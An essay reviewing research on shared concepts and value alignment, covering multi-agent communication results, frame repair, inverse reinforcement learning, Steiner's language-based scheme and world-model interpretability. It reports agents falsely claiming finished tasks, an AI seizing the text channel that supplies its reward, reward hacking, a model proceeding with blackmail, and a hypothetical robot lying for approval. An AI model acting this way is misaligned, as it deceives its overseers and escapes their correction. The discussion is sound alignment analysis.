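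The table gives the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlling both agents. The "same action" column shows how often both agents chose the same action on the same object when planning at the same time. The last column excludes mentions of things neither agent had seen.

| Messages | Tasks completed | Same action | Observation overlap | Belief overlap | Belief overlap, seen things only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
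| None | 71% | 94% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Each costs a turn | 53% | 1.5% | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Free | 41% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Messages nearly eliminated duplicated work, but the agents completed fewer tasks and their world models overlapped less. Success also fell with the study's two other language models, by 5 and 37 percentage points, when sending a message used up a turn. Judging the agents only by how well they divided the work would have wrongly suggested that the conversation was helping.

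Some of the divergence is harmless. Silent agents mostly did the same things, so they saw the same things. Agents that split up see different rooms and should use messages to share what they saw. However, when sending a message used up a turn, only 12% of the things agents mentioned were things the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. About two-thirds were things neither had seen. Agents were also slightly less likely to mention something new to their partner than if they had chosen at random from what they had seen. This gap was larger when messages didn't use up a turn, because agents kept repeating the same updates.

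In one task, the agents had to collect a kettle, a lamp and a backpack in the entryway and then put them on a chair, but the simulated house never contained a kettle. On the first step, the robot reported that it had already moved the kettle. The humanoid, which had just failed to find one, accepted this. The robot then said it couldn't find the kettle either, and the humanoid corrected it, saying this part was finished. They agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, and the humanoid eventually reported putting the kettle on a chair. The talking agents achieved none of this task's goals, while silent agents had achieved 83% of them.

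The measure also has a weakness, because its formula adds a mentioned object to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's. If we assume that the sender also believes in the imaginary toaster, belief overlap in the example above is 2/5, higher than if the sender had said nothing. Some of what the study counts as divergence may therefore be agreement on something false. The objects that neither agent has seen also include real ones named in the instruction, which an agent may sensibly mention in a plan.

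Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's main practical conclusion doesn't depend on how we count such cases. In several episodes, one agent reported that a job was done, the other confirmed it without looking, and both stopped early. Duplicating work is wasteful, but it means neither agent has to rely on the other's reports. Agents that divide the work need reports they can trust, and these agents, which ran on 2024 models, often didn't provide them.

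### Repairing a difference in meaning

When listeners notice a problem in human conversation, they often say so, either with a general "Huh?" or with a question such as "who?" that identifies the word that caused it. According to Gandolfi and colleagues, people tend to choose the form that locates the problem most precisely, and speakers correct themselves, if they can, before anyone has to ask. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis of chat logs, which found that language models started these clarifying exchanges far less often than people did and that early failures to start them predicted trouble later in the conversation.

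Many misunderstandings don't involve any one unclear word. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) imagine a client who asks for a poster that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". She wants bold shapes and very little text, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. They agree on the poster and its audience but differ on what "appealing" involves, and the client sees only the result. If she replies "make it less childish", the system may change the colours, which she liked, and leave all the text.

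Subramonyam and colleagues describe a person's or system's understanding of a concept in a particular task as a *frame*. It includes the attributes that matter, such as colour or amount of text, their preferred values, how they depend on one another, any fixed requirements, and which attributes have priority. Two frames can differ in any of these. The researchers group the ways of repairing a difference by what they change:

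- The client can change the information the system works from, for example by mentioning that children will see the poster from across a school hallway.
- She can change how the system reasons, perhaps by asking it to think of a children's museum instead of a birthday party.
- She can change the frame itself by telling it to put readability before novelty.

A repair starts with evidence that the two frames differ, such as a disappointing poster. One party tries to locate or correct the difference, the other accepts, rejects or modifies the correction, and both check the result. The repair ends when any remaining difference doesn't matter for the task, so the frames need not become identical.

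Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that AI systems display their frames so that a difference is easier to locate. They apply this to a program that writes quiz questions from a textbook. Its users found that it struggled to identify what to focus on. The program could list what it treats as signs of importance, such as how often a name appears, and a teacher could remove that item and give more weight to causes and effects. The researchers haven't tested this with users, and they warn that such a display may not faithfully show what happens inside the model. A model that can define a concept without using it could also accept a correction to its displayed frame without acting on it, so the teacher should judge the correction by the next set of questions.

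The same steps would work in the kitchen, but the person would have to correct the robot in terms it can check. Suppose she finds the shiny plate in the cupboard and asks the robot why it counts the plate as clean. The robot answers that it can see no dirt, so she learns that its frame leaves out germs. Telling it that "clean" means "no germs" would correct the definition, but the robot can't check for germs. It would be more useful to tell it that a plate isn't clean if someone has wiped it with a used cloth, because the robot can watch for that. To find out how much it has learned, she could let it see her rinse raw chicken juice off a plate under the cold tap. If it shelves that plate, it has learned a rule about cloths but still lacks her concept of a clean plate.

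## What shared concepts would contribute to value alignment

The person in the kitchen corrected the robot so that it would treat plates the way she wanted. *Value alignment* is the broader aim of having AI systems act in accordance with what people value. Some researchers argue that AI systems must share people's concepts before they can share their values. Others have hoped that an AI with the right concepts could simply be told to do what people want.

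### The case for concepts before values

The 2024 paper by Rane and colleagues uses two physicists to illustrate the problem. A follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton both talk about "motion", but the first wants to explain changes in a thing's qualities, while the second wants to explain the paths of projectiles. They would have trouble agreeing on which questions physics should answer. People disagree about values, sometimes violently, but they mostly conceive of the world in similar ways, and we can't assume that an AI system does.

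Developers commonly train chatbots by having people rank a model's outputs and then rewarding the kind people prefer. Rane and colleagues point out that this works on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how it changes the model's concepts or whether it makes them more human. LaCroix makes the related argument, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication.

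The argument for shared concepts applies to systems that have to act well in situations nobody anticipated. Simple machines don't need shared concepts. A lift door that reopens when something breaks a beam of light protects passengers without having a concept of a passenger, because engineers knew in advance what could go wrong.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring what a person wants from what she does. It has an advantage over copying her actions, because goals carry over to new situations. If an observer learns from watching her eat at home that she dislikes spinach, it can predict that she will avoid dishes with spinach in a restaurant.

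Let ζ be a record of the states she was in and the actions she took, and let R be a reward function, which says how much she values each outcome. By Bayes' rule,

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

and the probability of the record is the product, over all her actions, of

π(a | s; R, T)

This is the probability that someone who wants R and plans using the world model T takes action a in state s. Standard methods use the true T, which assumes that the person's world model is correct.

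Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how an observer can misjudge a person's preferences by misunderstanding how she sees the world. Alice wants coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it's unlocked will conclude that she likes fast food.

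Their remedy is to infer the goal and the person's world model together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

where T̃ is the simplified model that she actually plans with. To see how this works, suppose we watch Alice on three mornings in different parts of the city. On the first, the bakery opens onto the street, and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a closed courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. The numbers here are our own. When both places seem reachable, Alice follows her preference 90% of the time, and when the bakery seems unreachable, she always goes for fast food. All four combinations start out equally likely.

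| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of what we saw | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Bakery | no | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 83% |
| Fast food | yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 7% |
| Fast food | no | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 9% |

The standard method uses only the two "yes" rows and gives a 90% chance that Alice prefers fast food. Joint inference gives an 83% chance that she prefers the bakery. This result depends on the first morning. If we had seen only the two closed courtyards, joint inference would have given a 64% chance that she prefers fast food, compared with the standard method's 99%.

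Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much reward the wrong assumption can cost:

gap ≤ γ|R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards, |R|max is the largest reward in absolute value, and the last term measures how far the two models differ about any one action. The bound grows quickly with γ, but this shows only that the loss could be large. If a door is open in one model and shut in the other, the last term is 2. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then 180, although no gap could exceed 20.

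### The maze experiment

To test whether the error occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through mazes made of dark blue blocks, some of which had light blue notches that let a walker through. Each simulated walker preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but did not understand the notches, so it reached pink in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

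The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked them what each walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. The average human answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's results and 0.76 with the standard one's, though each correlation uses only four data points, one for each type of walker.

The researchers told participants in the instructions that walkers might not notice the notches, and that a goal could therefore seem out of reach. So the experiment shows that people can reason about someone else's view of a maze when they know what she might have missed, but not that they would think of this possibility themselves. The joint method had similar help, because the researchers had programmed in the two possible views. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that such a hard-coded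 list would not be enough.

The result also supports a slightly different claim from the one in the paper's title, because the observer succeeds by representing Alice's view alongside its own rather than adopting hers. The two can have the same concept of a door but different world models, because they disagree only about whether this door is locked. An assistant needs both views to help Alice, since the most useful thing it can do is tell her that the door is unlocked.

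### Steiner's scheme for learning values from language

In 2019 the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner described a more direct way to use shared concepts, and explained why he had come to doubt it. *The Artificial Intentional Stance* starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how we predict one another. We think about people's desires and abilities, not the particles they are made of, and Steiner wanted AI systems to do the same. He hoped they could learn this way of dividing up the world from human language, which already uses it.

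He was worried about *alien concepts*, which fit every training example but generalise wrongly, like that of the image classifier that took "wolf" to mean snow. A system could learn "human values" just as badly from a list of good and bad outcomes. The scheme tries to prevent this by giving words and the world a common representation:

1. Train a network to compress what its sensors receive into an internal state, and to predict the next observation from that state.
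2. Train it to compress sentences into the same kind of state and to reconstruct them.
3. Give it some sentences paired with the situations they describe, so that a sentence and its situation end up with similar states. The first two steps reduce the number of pairs it needs.
4. Give it a description of what people want, such as "human values satisfied", and compute the corresponding state.
5. Have it choose the actions that it predicts will bring the world closest to that state.

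The first three steps closely resemble the paired autoencoders that roboticists built for pushing cubes. Text and the world share associations but not dynamics, because what follows a sentence in text differs from what follows an event in the world. The last two steps are an execution map for an extremely ambitious instruction.

The three-word command only has to point to information about what people value, most of which the model already has. *Natural language alignment*, which describes a later approach of the same kind, reports that almost every conventional safety researcher its author consulted raised some version of the objection that three words can't contain enough information to specify those values. Models that learn from both text and images have since made the first three steps look fairly easy, but the last two are still difficult.

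### How optimisation strains a concept

In a post-mortem of his own scheme, Steiner thought it would help with everyday requests, such as turning "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions. But he doubted that it would model people the way they want to be modelled, and he thought step 5 would put too much stress on the concepts because of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once someone optimises for it.

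A concept that is slightly wrong everywhere would do little harm. Let u(x) be how good an outcome x really is and v(x) the system's estimate, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If x* is the best outcome and x̂ is the one the system rates highest, then

u(x̂) ≥ v(x̂) − ε ≥ v(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

so the system loses at most 2ε. The danger is a concept that is nearly right in familiar cases and badly wrong somewhere else. Suppose the robot's "clean" greatly overrates one outcome in a thousand. If it only sorts the plates it is given, it will seldom meet one. If it compares 10,000 possible plans and picks the one with the highest rating, about ten of them will be overrated, and it will probably choose one of those. It might varnish the plates, which would make them shine more than any washing could.

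The way a system uses a concept matters as much as the concept. A network that generates faces will produce an ordinary one when asked for a typical example, but searching for the image that a classifier scores highest as a face may lead far from any real face. Steiner suggested looking for decision procedures that put less strain on concepts and for training that narrows the gap between the cases a system has learned from and the cases it acts in. His later post *Goodhart* mentions a cruder remedy, checking more thoroughly. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring, and the dolphins learn to tear litter into smaller pieces, the trainers can inspect the whole pool before handing out any fish, which works only as long as they can recognise a dirty pool.

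### Aiming at the text instead of the world

One commenter thought the scheme would fail in a simpler way, because a system whose goal is to receive the text "you did what we wanted" can take control of whatever supplies it. Changing the wording wouldn't help, because taking over the text channel would still be the most reliable plan.

Steiner agreed that the problem was serious and traced it to step 3. In the paired examples, every description comes from a person at a keyboard, so the most accurate way to predict the descriptions is to model the keyboard. But he thought the first two steps would work against this, because they reward the system for finding patterns common to language and the world. If a system had seized its text channel, an ordinary description would be something like "a swarm of nanomachines is protecting the text channel", which is very different from "human values satisfied".

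He wasn't sure that this reply worked, since a powerful enough learner would also discover the keyboard in the first two steps. He couldn't drop the paired examples either, because without them the system might settle on some other way of matching language to the world, as with robot D, which had "fork" and "bowl" the wrong way round. He also saw a problem with "you did what we wanted" as a goal, because a system can achieve it by changing what we want. He suggested specifying human values as of 2020.

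### Understanding a value and being moved by it

A system could have a perfect concept of human values and still not care about them. Steven Byrnes observes in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* that people can attach a good or bad feeling to almost any concept, including the moon, though it's unclear what it would mean for the moon to be good. He thinks this ability is built into how brains learn. On this view, two people can have the same concept of the moon and opposite feelings about it. The model that recognised its own plan as blackmail and went ahead shows that something similar can happen in AI systems.

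Knowing a concept and being motivated by it aren't wholly independent, though. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But language models learn concepts such as honesty very early, from human writing, and he argues that this makes those concepts more likely to shape the motives that models acquire in later training. Training a model on ethical advice changed how it acted as well as what it said, which fits this idea.

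An agent that shares our concepts may still learn the wrong goal. Brown and Young (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features strongly influenced which goals the agents pursued in these environments, and goals learned early could persist and affect later ones. A robot could therefore have separate concepts of germs and shine but still learn to pursue shine, because shine was the more noticeable difference between the plates it was rewarded for and the rest.

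Suppose someone asks a robot to give the guests clean plates. Here are five ways it could go wrong.

| What the robot does | Source of the failure | Would a shared concept of "clean" prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serves a shiny plate covered in bacteria | It takes "clean" to mean "no visible dirt" | Yes |
| Wipes every plate with a dirty cloth | It believes that cloths remove germs | No, its world model is wrong |
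| Heats the plates until they crack | It pursues "clean" and ignores everything else the person wants | No, though understanding the whole request might |
| Says it has washed the plates when it hasn't | It wants approval | No, and the concept may make the lie more convincing |
| Serves well-washed plates that one guest refuses because they once held pork | The guest and the host mean different things by "clean" | No, it has to find out whose concept applies |

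Kim says that if people and machines had exactly the same vocabulary of concepts, alignment would be "easier, not easy". We could then state the value we want and concentrate on the technical problem of getting a system to pursue it.

### Starting from the AI's world model

Thane Ruthenis argues for a bolder conclusion in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. Suppose researchers could read and edit everything in an advanced AI's world model, while its goals and plans remained opaque. He thinks that this would be enough to align it. People's values concern abstract things such as friendship, while the easiest things to train an AI on are shallow measurements such as button presses. If researchers could find the concept of friendship inside the world model, they could aim the system at that. He describes three ways to do this:

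- Fine-tune the existing AI so that it pursues the concept.
- Keep the world model, discard the rest of the AI, and train a new decision-maker on top of it. This avoids inheriting any bad goals that the old one had.
- Keep the world model and write the search procedure by hand, which would give the researchers the most control.

One commenter objected that two agents with the same concepts can have very different purposes. Ruthenis agreed, replying that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want paperclips. Under his plan, researchers would give the AI a goal defined in terms of concepts it already has.

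He doubts that an AI's world model will contain "human values" as one neat concept, since people's values may be too incoherent. He has more hope for indirect targets, such as the process by which people work out what they value, corrigibility, or doing what the person giving an order means. If none of these works, researchers could study the extracted world model for ideas.

The plan depends on finding human concepts in the model in a readable form. Ruthenis relies partly on the hypothesis behind natural latents and partly on the argument that every part of a mind must be able to consult its world model, which should force that world model into a consistent format. He admits that the evidence from existing networks is mixed. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model writes about the tower as if it were there, but doesn't mention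 the tower when asked about Rome. If its world model were unified, the one edit would have changed both behaviors.

Even if the format is consistent, the second and third routes run a powerful search over a learned concept, and Steiner's scheme ran into trouble at that step. Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda* aims to build a readable, standalone world model. It also treats safety as far from trivial, because a world model powerful enough to be useful would be the product of strong optimisation.

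### Alignment as translation

Wentworth's *Alignment as Translation* considers an AI whose world model is so precise that it doesn't need the concepts "tree" or "human" and works with their components instead. Wentworth regards translating between that model and what people want as the central problem of alignment. A newsletter summary notes that the post's methods reduce the amount of translation needed but don't explain how to do the first translation. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the worst case, in which human concepts can't be translated into the AI's terms at all, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. Full value alignment would then be impossible.

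Translation has to work in both directions. Roman Leventov describes alignment as two agents with different observations and interests trying to agree on how to manage something they both care about. They exchange symbols, update their own models, and look for a plan that each judges beneficial under its own model. They can act for a while, observe the results, and talk again. He expects that AI systems will soon perceive more than people do, so people will have more to learn from the exchange, as chess grandmasters did when they studied AlphaZero. His account deliberately sets aside deception and the balance of power, which are among the main problems that shared concepts leave unsolved.

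Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that people differ in what they notice before they disagree over values. In the same public controversy, one person may see a safety risk, another a civil-rights issue and a third an economic opportunity. On this account, nobody can reason about something without a *state representation* of it, a compressed summary that keeps enough information to predict, evaluate or act. Takahashi therefore wants AI systems to map one person's representation into a form that another can work with, and to make clear what the mapping loses. The goal is "processability, not agreement", because people who notice different things catch different errors. Takahashi thus abandons the aim of getting everyone to share the same concepts. The programme is theoretical so far, and its empirical testing is left to future work.

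### Whose concept of fairness?

There may be good reason to give up that hope. Rane and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that people often differ over complex concepts such as love and democracy, even when they have grounded their words in similar experiences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that guidelines for AI tend to state values vaguely. Developers then have to interpret the words, and may do so differently from one system to the next.

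Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to share out night shifts fairly. One nurse thinks everyone should work the same number, another thinks parents of small children should work fewer, and a third thinks long service should count. The system could understand all three concepts and predict which rota each nurse would call fair, but it would still have to choose one. Steiner's scheme would hide this choice, because it would turn the word "fair" into one internal state. That state might favour whichever sense was most common in the training text, or blend the three into a sense that none of the nurses holds.

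Rane and colleagues set a more modest standard, under which an AI should share people's concepts at least as well as people share them with one another. A system that met this standard would treat "fair" as disputed. It could show the nurses how the three rotas differ and ask them to decide, as people already do through votes, negotiations and courts. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. For the hospital, that would mean revisiting the decision when the staff changes or when a nurse who accepted the rota later finds it unfair.
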